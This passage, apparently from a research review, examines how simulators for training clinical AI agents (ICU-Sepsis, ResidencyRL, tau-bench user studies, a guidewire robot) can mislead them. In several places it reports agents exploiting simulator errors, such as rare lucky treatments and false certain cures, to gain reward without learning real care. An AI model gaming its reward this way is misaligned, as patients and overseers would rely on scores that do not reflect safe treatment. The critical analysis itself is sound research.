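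Sun and Tang conclude that the shorter steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for better survival is weak. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but after weighting, the hourly estimate for the one-hour policy was only as informative as 48 stays. Its confidence interval ran from 93.5 to 97.9, which includes the clinicians' score. Shorter steps make such estimates less informative because they give a policy more chances to depart from what the clinicians did. Past records can therefore show that the step length changes the treatment, but not which treatment is better. MedGym's patient models predict over any interval, so they avoid the choice of step, but they still depend on when clinicians took their measurements.

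### ICU-Sepsis and treatments almost never tried

ICU-Sepsis, the public table of probabilities mentioned earlier, was built using most of these steps. Choudhary and colleagues started from about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and divided their stays into four-hour blocks, each described by 47 features. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into roughly 750 states, and the researchers added others for survival, death and the end of the simulation. The actions are the usual 25 pairs of doses, and the only reward is 1 for a patient alive at 90 days.

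Many state-action pairs were too rare to give reliable transition probabilities, so Choudhary and colleagues counted an action as *admissible* in a state only if clinicians took it there more than 20 times. They removed states with no admissible action, which left 716 states.

The AI Clinician's developers had set this threshold at 5, and Choudhary and colleagues compared that setting with a threshold of 20. The best possible policy saves 96% of simulated patients at a threshold of 5 and 88% at 20, although only 77% of patients survived in the real data. Simulated stays under the best policy at 5 also averaged 24.8 steps, compared with 13.3 in the records. The researchers suspect that the agent had found rare actions that happened to end well. When they removed actions at random, results varied more at the lower threshold, as one would expect if its best policy relied on a few chance successes.

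Such entries are easy to find when treatments have been tried only a few times. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time. If clinicians tried it six times, the chance that it worked every time is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. Among 1,000 such treatments, about 47 would look like certain cures, as some did in GYMIC. With 21 tries, the chance falls to about 1 in 46,000, but the estimated success rate still has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Requiring more tries therefore removes the false certain cures but leaves many smaller errors.

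When an agent picks an inadmissible action, Choudhary and colleagues' simulator substitutes a randomly chosen admissible one. They could have made inadmissible actions fatal, but that would have invented an outcome and let agents score well merely by learning to avoid those actions. Because of the substitution, a policy that picks doses at random saves 78% of simulated patients, the same as a policy that imitates the clinicians. The substitution is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it prevents an agent from learning that an extreme dose is dangerous. For example, if clinicians never gave healthy-looking patients a massive dose of vasopressors, the simulator replaces that dose with an admissible one.

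The table also keeps any confounding within a state. A clinician may see that one of two patients assigned to the same state is sicker and give that patient more of the drug. Choudhary and colleagues give further reasons not to use ICU-Sepsis to guide treatment. For instance, vasopressor doses should change gradually, but a policy based only on the current state may change them abruptly.

### Hindsight in case descriptions

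For agents that diagnose patients through conversation or by ordering tests, developers often take the case description from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay. If the agent orders a test the real patient never had, a language model generates the result, often using the final diagnosis. Either step can give the agent information that exists only because the diagnosis is already known.

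Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured these leaks with HINDAUDIT, an audit of 27,489 emergency admissions across 50 common diagnosis groups in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They separated three channels through which hindsight could reach an agent: the diagnosis given to the simulator, the rest of the after-the-fact record given to the simulator, and the case description that the agent reads.

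To test the first two, Zhu and colleagues trained statistical models, which they call judges, to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results. If a simulator leaks the answer, its results should be more revealing to a judge than real ones. The researchers wrote down the measure and the decision rule before each test, and none of the five registered tests on the simulators met its rule. Giving a simulator the diagnosis raised a judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and simulated results were always less revealing than real ones. Language models that had only been instructed to supply results kept 16% to 62% of the real diagnostic signal, depending on the model and the judge. Simulators trained on real records kept 70% to 84%.

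One of the five tests measured an agent's accuracy, but it was largely inconclusive because the agent hardly used the laboratory results. It was right in 20.7% of cases with real results and 19.6% with none. In a later, exploratory analysis, Zhu and colleagues looked at 175 patients with conditions that laboratory tests usually establish, such as kidney failure. A stronger agent's accuracy on these patients was 4 percentage points higher when the simulator had the full record than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. The simulator may have made patients too typical. With the full record, it changed 61% of unexpectedly normal results to the abnormal ones a textbook would predict, compared with 39% without it. An agent trained on such results would seldom see a patient whose tests look normal despite the disease.

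The case description mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to diagnose the same patients from different descriptions. The presentation-time text contained the patient's earlier medical history and what staff noted on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. A language model wrote the benchmark-style summary from the discharge record, and the summary was checked to make sure it did not state the diagnosis. The discharge history was the doctor's own account. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

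| Text | Four models | Diagnosis terms deleted | Repeat on new patients | Six agents that order tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 | 23.5 | – |
| Presentation-time text | 25.4 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 30.7 |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Discharge history | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

The first result came from an exploratory analysis of 1,053 patients. Zhu and colleagues then registered a repeat on 1,091 others, requiring both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The repeat succeeded, with gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points, but the new patients came from the same hospital and the registration was internal. An earlier registered test of the summaries had failed because it compared the confidence of two classifiers that expressed confidence differently, although accuracy in that test rose by 13.4 points. The size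 of the gaps is less certain than their direction, because they shrank to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 for the discharge history when the researchers reworded the instructions to one model.

Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gaps almost unchanged, because other words still suggest the diagnosis. "Black, tarry stools", for example, suggests bleeding in the gut. The doctor who first saw the patient might have learned about the stools by asking, but whoever wrote the discharge summary might also have picked out that detail because the bleeding was known by then. MIMIC-IV contains no notes from that first doctor, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each source. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. Their presentation-time text borrows the medical history from the discharge summary, so it could also contain some hindsight, which would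 shrink the gap. But that text was only 0.2 points more useful than the patient's sex and main complaint, so any such effect must be small.

The six agents that ordered tests ranked in nearly the same order whichever text they read, so developers who only want to know which agent is best may lose little by using discharge summaries. The audit did not cover training, however. An agent trained on these summaries can learn to wait for important details that someone has already selected, instead of asking for them.

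### Whether a simulator should keep measurement habits

A simulator that models only the patient leaves out clinicians' habits, which also shape the real records a deployed agent will read. In those records, a missing lactate test usually means that nobody was worried. An agent trained on complete measurements will not have learned to use that clue, and may do badly when values are missing.

A simulator that reproduces one hospital's testing habits trains an agent to suit that hospital. In the lactate example, a patient who has been tested has a 53% chance of high lactate. At a hospital that tests everyone on admission, that chance would be only 20%, the rate among all patients. An agent that has learned to treat patients more aggressively as soon as a result appears would overtreat most of the second hospital's patients.

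Developers can avoid this problem by modeling staff's measurement habits in the part of the simulator that produces the record, not the part that updates the patient's condition. Sun and Tang's notation already separates the two. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the patient's next condition, and the observation rule $\Omega(o \mid s)$ gives what staff record about it. A decision to order a lactate test belongs in $\Omega$. The agent then sees realistic gaps in the record, but can't make a simulated patient healthier by not measuring something. Developers can also vary $\Omega$ during training, as roboticists vary friction, so that the agent doesn't depend on one hospital's routine.

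Fitting the two parts separately is hard because records do not contain lactate values for untested patients. In the example, the records contain 18 high values from 34 tests. If a developer assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones, the estimate is about 53 patients in 100 with high lactate. If the developer assumes that all untested patients are normal, the estimate is 18. The true number is 20, so the second assumption is much better here, but the developer could not tell that from the records. A hospital could find out by measuring lactate in a random sample of all its patients.

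Researchers have begun to evaluate policies that respond to what is missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) does this with records from 13,943 sepsis patients, for the case where a reward's chance of being missing depends on its value. No rewards were missing from these records, so the researchers deleted 20% to 80% of the rewards using their own rule. Their estimate stayed close to the one from complete data, while the other methods' errors grew. Clinicians' reasons for not measuring something may be more complicated than that rule.

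Testing habits will also change once an agent is in use. If it recommends lactate tests for more patients, having a test result will no longer be much of a warning sign, even in the hospital that supplied the training data. Chasalow and colleagues describe a related difficulty for agents that keep learning while in use, whose earlier guesses about missing values influence which data they collect next. Developers who keep the observation rule separate from the model of the patient's physiology could refit the rule to the new records without changing the model.

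## Patients and users played by language models

An agent learning to interview patients needs a simulator of how people talk as well as how they fall ill. A lactate result enters the record because a clinician ordered a test, whereas a symptom comes up in a consultation because the patient mentioned it or the agent asked, and people differ in what they mention. Developers now usually use a language model to generate what the simulated patient says.

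### How developers make a language-model patient

Developers can give a language-model patient a persona and disclosure rules in addition to the written case. The persona describes the patient's temperament and way of speaking, and the disclosure rules specify which facts the patient volunteers and which the agent has to ask for.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) publishes the instructions for one of its patients, Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator with swollen lips. The swelling is caused by lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she began taking two weeks earlier. Her persona is polite and very quiet. If the agent asks about medicines, she says only that she takes a blood pressure pill. She names it only if the agent asks for the drug's exact name or class, and a general question about her medical history isn't enough.

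In the published conversation, the agent first checks that Wendi can breathe and swallow, then asks about her medicines and the name of the pill. It records a diagnosis of a reaction to lisinopril and a plan to stop the drug and send her to an emergency department.

The researchers draw each patient's age, home city, ethnicity and personality from US statistics and choose one of 81 conditions. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then writes a case to fit, using symptoms from the public dataset DDXPlus. Another automated check removes cases that make no medical sense. The resulting cases avoid the hindsight in discharge summaries, but they are not based on real patients and they describe illness as a language model would.

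A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, plays the patient. It keeps its replies under about 50 words and answers only the first question if the agent asks several at once. It checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of mistake, such as knowing more than the patient plausibly could or being too cooperative. It can't see the agent's reasoning or the grading criteria, so it has fewer chances to confirm the agent's guesses by accident.

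The rule about answering one question at a time affects what the agent learns about the patient. When the agent asks Wendi whether she smokes, drinks or uses recreational substances, she says no. That is true of smoking, but according to her case she has a drink or two at weekends, and the agent never finds out.

### How ResidencyRL trains its agent

Liévin and colleagues trained their agent, which also started as Gemini 3.5 Flash, in three kinds of environment. Ordinary online consultations, drawn from 49,870 cases, made up 83% of the training conversations. Another 15% came from 5,000 cases in which the diagnosis depends on a hidden fact, as Wendi's does. The last 2% came from 2,583 adversarial cases, in which a patient may play down a heart attack or resist going to hospital. The patient gives in after one direct question at the lowest difficulty and keeps up the deception over several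 turns at the highest.

The agent can exchange up to 60 messages with the patient. It also submits a diagnosis, a list of alternatives, an urgency level, a management plan, clinical notes and a plain-language summary for the patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the conversation and these documents against the case. The reward is

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}d + \tfrac{3}{9}m + \tfrac{1}{9}h + \tfrac{1}{9}c + \tfrac{1}{9}n + \tfrac{1}{9}s\right) - P,$$

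where $d$ is the score for diagnosis, $m$ for management, $h$ for history-taking, $c$ for communication, $n$ for notes and $s$ for conversational style, each between 0 and 1. The penalty $P$ can reach 3. In an adversarial case, one missed warning sign costs 3 points, as much as a perfect performance in all six areas earns. Long conversations cost 0.1 points at 30 turns, rising to 1 point at 40.

The agent attempts each case several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, as in the dementia-care method T²-GRPO. During training, the median conversation grew from about 18 turns to 23. Without the length penalty, the agent tended to run through every possible symptom.

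On 200 new adversarial cases, the trained agent missed a warning sign in 31.5% of conversations, compared with 45.5% for the original model. It failed to ask a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. The share of conversations with a good list of possible diagnoses rose from 81% to 88%, but only from 86.4% to 88.4% on ordinary cases. The trained agent underestimated the urgency of a patient's condition no less often than the original model. These tests used the same kind of simulated patient and the same grading system as training, so Liévin and colleagues treat the results mainly as a sign that the agent had learned what its reward encouraged.

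They give more weight to tests that differ from the training environment. On AgentClinic, a benchmark with its own simulated patients, accuracy after training rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on exam questions and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on hospital records. Neither gain was statistically significant. CRAFT-MD, another benchmark, compares diagnosis from a complete written case with diagnosis after an interview. The original model got 81.3% right from the written case and 58.1% after an interview, a loss of 23.2 points. The trained agent got 84.5% and 62.8%, a loss of 21.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore also appeared without an interview.

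Clinicians favored the trained agent much more strongly. In 97 blinded comparisons on cases that other clinicians had written, they preferred it 87.6% of the time overall and 90.7% for completeness of information gathering. But the patients in those conversations were language models too. Cancer specialists who reviewed a separate set noted that the agent often asked several questions in one message, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

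Liévin and colleagues also note that all the simulated patients were English-speaking Americans who communicated by typing, that training covered only single visits, and that the agent never saw the results of its treatment. They add that the automatic grader was too favourable to the trained agent. A related Google system, AMIE, has been tested in a feasibility study with real patients, but the ResidencyRL agent has not, and its developers say it is an open question whether its skills carry over.

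### Correct facts and realistic behaviour

Factual consistency means that a simulated patient never contradicts the case record. Behavioural fidelity means that the patient also responds as real people would in the same situation. Let $c$ stand for the person's medical facts and circumstances, $h$ for the conversation so far, including the agent's latest message, and $y$ for the reply. If $q$ is the simulator's distribution of replies and $p$ is the distribution among real people, behavioural fidelity requires

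$$q(y \mid c, h) = p(y \mid c, h)$$

for every conversation the agent might produce. This is interventional correctness applied to talk, with the agent's questions as the actions. Factual consistency only rules out replies that conflict with $c$, so a patient can pass that test while being far too articulate, cooperative or forthcoming.

Suppose a patient has a painful calf after a long flight, which suggests a blood clot. To use invented figures, 90% of such patients in the simulator mention the flight without being asked, but only 40% of real patients do. All of them answer truthfully if asked. The agent loses 1 point of reward if it misses the flight and 0.15 points if it asks about travel, because the question lengthens the conversation. In the simulator, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.1 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent learns not to ask. With real patients,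 asking would prevent an average loss of 0.6 points. The trained agent therefore misses the flight in 60% of real patients, although no simulated patient said anything false.

Simulated patients who are too reluctant cause the opposite error. An agent that usually finds a hidden fact by persisting will keep questioning people who have nothing to hide. A length penalty like the one in ResidencyRL discourages this, but the penalty is the same whether a patient would talk for an hour or give up after ten questions.

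### Real people asking for medical advice

In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people and simulated patients on the same task. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

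Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

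| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition mentioned by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

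Participants had the whole scenario in front of them but often left details out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant later added more in only seven of those. In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

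The second loss came after the model gave its advice. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones from the model's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use simple language and not invent symptoms. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times. The simulated participants chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, at least 13 percentage points more often than real people, and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, at least 26 points more often.

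The simulated participants also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. If half of all people would choose correctly in a scenario, ten people picked at random would all be right or all be wrong only about once in 500 tries. The ten runs were therefore more like repeated answers from one person than answers from ten different people.

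The simulation also could not show which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated and real accuracy rose together point for point, a line fitted through the scenarios would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so accuracy with simulated users did not predict accuracy with real ones.

One limit of the study is that its human participants were not ill. A person in pain might describe symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to describe them well. The simulated participants had short instructions with no persona or disclosure rules, and the researchers added the simulation experiment after registering their plan for the main study. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer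 models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people would get better results with them.

An agent like ResidencyRL's, which learns to ask for missing details, could reduce the first loss. Its training addresses the second less directly. The grader scores the agent's communication, including its summary for the patient, but the simulation ends before the patient decides whether to follow the advice.

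### Customers in place of patients

Researchers have made more detailed comparisons in customer service, where mistakes do little harm and success is easier to define. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a customer change a flight or return a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. An automatic check then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one.

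Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people and then 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people did every task, which showed how much human customers differ from one another. The table compares the human customers with GPT-4o in the same role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
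|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To turn each pair of rates into a score, Zhou and colleagues compute

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100,$$

where $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ is the human rate. Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. An overall index averages four such areas of behaviour with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate matched the rate with people, and how closely the model's ratings of the service matched people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

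Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to be less accusatory than people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. It was lower with four models that their developers had trained to imitate people or play characters, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

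Language models also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. After reading the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the customers had, by 1.11 points on a short scale, and as more worth using again. The automatic check often disagreed with customers too, as they considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that it marked as failures. Making simulated users behave more realistically would not correct these grading errors.

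### Whose behaviour the simulator resembles

An agent's success rate can depend on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a difference of about 9 points for progress. Getting similar results with several simulated customers would rule out that mistake, but those customers could still all be more cooperative than people.

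The same study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four of 18 tasks, which the researchers had chosen by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks that succeeded in none of the five runs, three that succeeded in one, and so on up to five, so the simulated success rate on the chosen tasks averages exactly 50%. Their calibration error is

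$$\sum_i w_i \left|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. The last column subtracts each group's success rate from 50%.

| Group | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) | Simulated minus real success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
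| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 | 9.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 | 6.3 |

For young speakers of Standard American English, the simulation estimates the agent's average success rate almost exactly because its overestimates on some tasks offset its underestimates on others. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and on only 39.0% of those it had completed in three of five attempts.

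Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. When an agent failed a task five times out of five, bad luck probably played a small part, so the agent would succeed more often in a repeat with any user. This inflates every group's calibration error, but it can't explain the differences between groups, because all of them had the same tasks and were compared against the same simulated results.

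Seshadri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the agent's success between countries, but the difference between dialects in the United States was significant even after they allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The dialect gap widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers, although the second group had only 22 people.

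The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. An agent trained on the simulated customers would get much more practice correcting its own errors than noticing that a customer had misunderstood.

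In both studies, people played a part, and the researchers warn that their figures may not hold in medicine. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that differences in personal style and culture would matter more in longer conversations about health, but they did not test this. The findings are still relevant to how developers make simulated patients diverse. ResidencyRL draws ethnicity and first names from census figures, but giving a simulated patient a different name does not guarantee that the model will describe pain or answer a doctor as people from that ethnic group do.

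### Personas and physicians' checks

A language model told only to act as a patient is too helpful, and developers mainly address this by giving it a persona. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,428 cases from records of real visits to general practitioners. GPT-4o-mini plays all the patients, each of whom has one of six personalities, such as impatient, distrustful or inclined to play down symptoms. Each patient also has one of three levels of language skill, a good or poor memory for medical history, and one of three levels of confusion, which makes 108 possible personas.

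The agent can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. When Chen and colleagues made agents ask for information instead of giving it to them at the start, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points. Having to choose tests lowered it by another 7.0 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist.

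The benchmark also shows how a narrow simulator can shape an agent's behaviour. DoctorAgent-RL, an earlier system, learned in an environment where it could only ask questions or diagnose. Given the full set of actions, it spent 36.7% of its turns repeating questions. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained in their own environment repeated questions in only 1% of turns. Even with a training method that penalised unsafe decisions separately, the model missed 82.1% of necessary referrals, compared with 89.6% before training.

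Two senior physicians checked a random sample of complete conversations from this environment. They rated the simulated patients highly for factual consistency, clinical realism and adherence to the persona, and largely agreed with each other. The clinicians who compared the ResidencyRL agent with the original model also judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic for both agents. Such checks are useful because physicians have seen enough real patients to notice when a simulated one contradicts the case, talks like a textbook or fails to show an assigned trait such as impatience.

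A physician who reads one conversation at a time can't see whether simulated patients vary as much as real ones do. In Bean and colleagues' study, each of the ten simulated participants who made the same choice might have looked believable alone. A high score for adherence to the persona means that a model told to be distrustful sounds distrustful to a doctor. The score doesn't measure how many real patients are distrustful, what they hold back, or which question would persuade them to reveal it, though an agent in training learns from all three.

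Changing a simulator's instructions can make it behave more like real people, but not reliably. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some groups where it had been large. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had measured and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in predicting the agent's success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They regard this as a small first experiment and don't conclude that better instructions are bound to fail.

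A developer could instead adjust the simulator until each behaviour is as common as it is among people. This would correct the excess of politeness and long messages, but the behaviours could still occur at the wrong times. Suppose 10% of real patients' messages express annoyance, nearly all of them after the agent has repeated a question or ignored an answer. If a simulator expresses annoyance in a random 10% of messages, the rate is right, but the agent can't learn from the annoyance what it did wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of how customers react to errors, which counts reactions across all messages instead of only those that follow a mistake.

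## How a simulator's errors can reach patients

A simulated patient who gets annoyed at the wrong moments does no harm in itself. Before an error like this can hurt a real patient, five things have to happen:

1. The simulator is wrong about something that affects treatment.
2. Training leads the agent to a policy that relies on the error.
3. The developers' evaluation misses the problem, for instance because they test the policy in the same simulator.
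4. A hospital, clinic or app puts the policy into use.
5. The people who receive its advice act on it without noticing the mistake.

If any one of these doesn't happen, the error can't hurt the patient. But a second check helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If evaluation and clinicians each miss half of all errors, and do so independently, a quarter get past both. If instead half of all errors are subtle, and both checks miss every subtle error and catch every obvious one, each check still misses half, but half of all errors get past both.

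The first two steps are well supported. Every simulator leaves something out, and agents have learned to exploit errors such as GYMIC's guaranteed cures. An error has no effect if the policy never encounters it, as when the simulator overrates a drug the agent cannot prescribe. But an agent can improve on usual care only by departing from it. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and that every learned policy chose this option less often. Some of the extra treatment may be an improvement and some may result from simulator errors, but the agent's score does not distinguish between them.

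### A guidewire agent outside its simulator

Research on stroke treatment provides the clearest measurement of how much a simulator's own score can miss. To remove a clot from an artery in the brain, a specialist threads a thin guidewire up through the aorta and into the neck. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer the wire from the aortic arch into one of two neck arteries. The agent received the target, the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, and its own last action as inputs. It could rotate the wire and move it forwards or back.

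In the simulator, the agent reached the target in 81% of attempts. The researchers then connected it to a robot and a 3D-printed plastic model of the same patient's arteries, with X-ray images to track the wire. The agent succeeded in 23% of 200 attempts in this setup.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in control and tracking accumulated along the route. If the route consisted of ten independent manoeuvres, success rates of 98% and 86% per manoeuvre would produce overall rates close to 81% and 23%. The agent's successful runs were fast, with a median of 60 seconds, so it had learned something useful about steering, but it could not recover after entering a wrong branch.

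This result is only partly comparable with a gap in drug treatment. The plastic arteries had no blood flow or pulse, their walls did not stretch like those of real vessels, and they reproduced one person's anatomy, so the success rate in real patients could be higher or lower than 23%. The researchers also deliberately tested the agent without further training, so it had no chance to adjust to the robot. Engineers can measure and correct friction and control delays on the bench, but an unrecorded weak heart is harder to find, and nobody can repeat the patient's treatment 200 times to look for it.

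### What the AI Clinician's first results showed

The AI Clinician's developers derived its policy from a table of transition probabilities estimated from hospital records, which is in effect a simulator. They could not test the policy on patients, so they used records they had held back, in which patients died less often when clinicians had given doses close to the agent's suggestions. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concluded that dosing of this kind exceeds "by many-fold" a clinician's lifetime experience in improving outcomes.

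That conclusion does not follow, because clinicians and the agent may agree more often about patients who are easier to treat. In an invented example, the agent's doses match the clinicians' for 80 of 100 mildly ill patients and 20 of 100 severely ill ones. If 95% of the mild group and 60% of the severe group survive regardless of dose, the result is as follows.

| | Doses matched | Doses differed |
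|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 76 of 80 survive | 19 of 20 survive |
| Severely ill | 12 of 20 survive | 48 of 80 survive |
| All patients | 88% survive | 67% survive |

Following the agent appears to save 21 patients in every 100, although the dose made no difference to anyone. Adjusting for severity would reduce this error, but only to the extent that the records capture severity.

Other critics found weaknesses in the way such policies are built. Gottesman and colleagues showed how much the recommendations can depend on a random start, and Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the AI Clinician's threshold for rare actions lets a policy score well because of lucky outcomes. The AI Clinician's good score on past records is therefore weak evidence that its doses would help patients, though neither result proves that they would cause harm.

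### Limits on what the agent may do

Developers can forbid dangerous actions, and narrow enough limits will stop many errors, whatever the simulator got wrong. The AI Clinician's team tried a milder version of this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They asked expert clinicians to help define four hazards, then counted them in the records.

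| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Clinicians' choices that met the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

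Clinicians made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

A penalty only discourages an action, and the retrained agent still recommended a hazardous one at 1.9% of decision points. A filter between the agent and the clinician could block all such recommendations. But clinicians were probably right to make some of the choices it would block. The records include dying patients for whom staff had decided not to treat low blood pressure, and patients with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. A strict filter would impose the wrong treatment on some of these patients.

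Limits also protect only against hazards that somebody has listed. Festor and colleagues name several they did not include, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure. The agent in the fluid example makes this mistake, and any general limit would allow it because the large volume was an ordinary dose. A rule could prevent the mistake if the chart recorded the patient's weak heart, but in the example it does not.

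### Whether clinicians catch the error

A doctor who reviews each recommendation may know things that the chart leaves out. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six sepsis patients and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

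The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure was 92% when requests for a senior opinion were counted too. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse, following a script, argued for an unsafe recommendation, 2 of the 38 doctors gave in, both junior.

These rates probably overstate how well doctors catch unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and the researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. The doctors were also under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. An error learned from a simulator may look like ordinary advice, and doctors might then stop it no more often than they stop safe advice.

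Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If doctors stop 83% of the wrong ones, 17 get through. If the errors look ordinary and doctors stop only 29%, 71 get through. In both cases, doctors also reject about 260 of the 900 good recommendations, which removes much of the agent's benefit. It is hard to stop wrong recommendations without also rejecting good ones, because an agent meant to improve on usual care will sometimes give surprising advice that is right.

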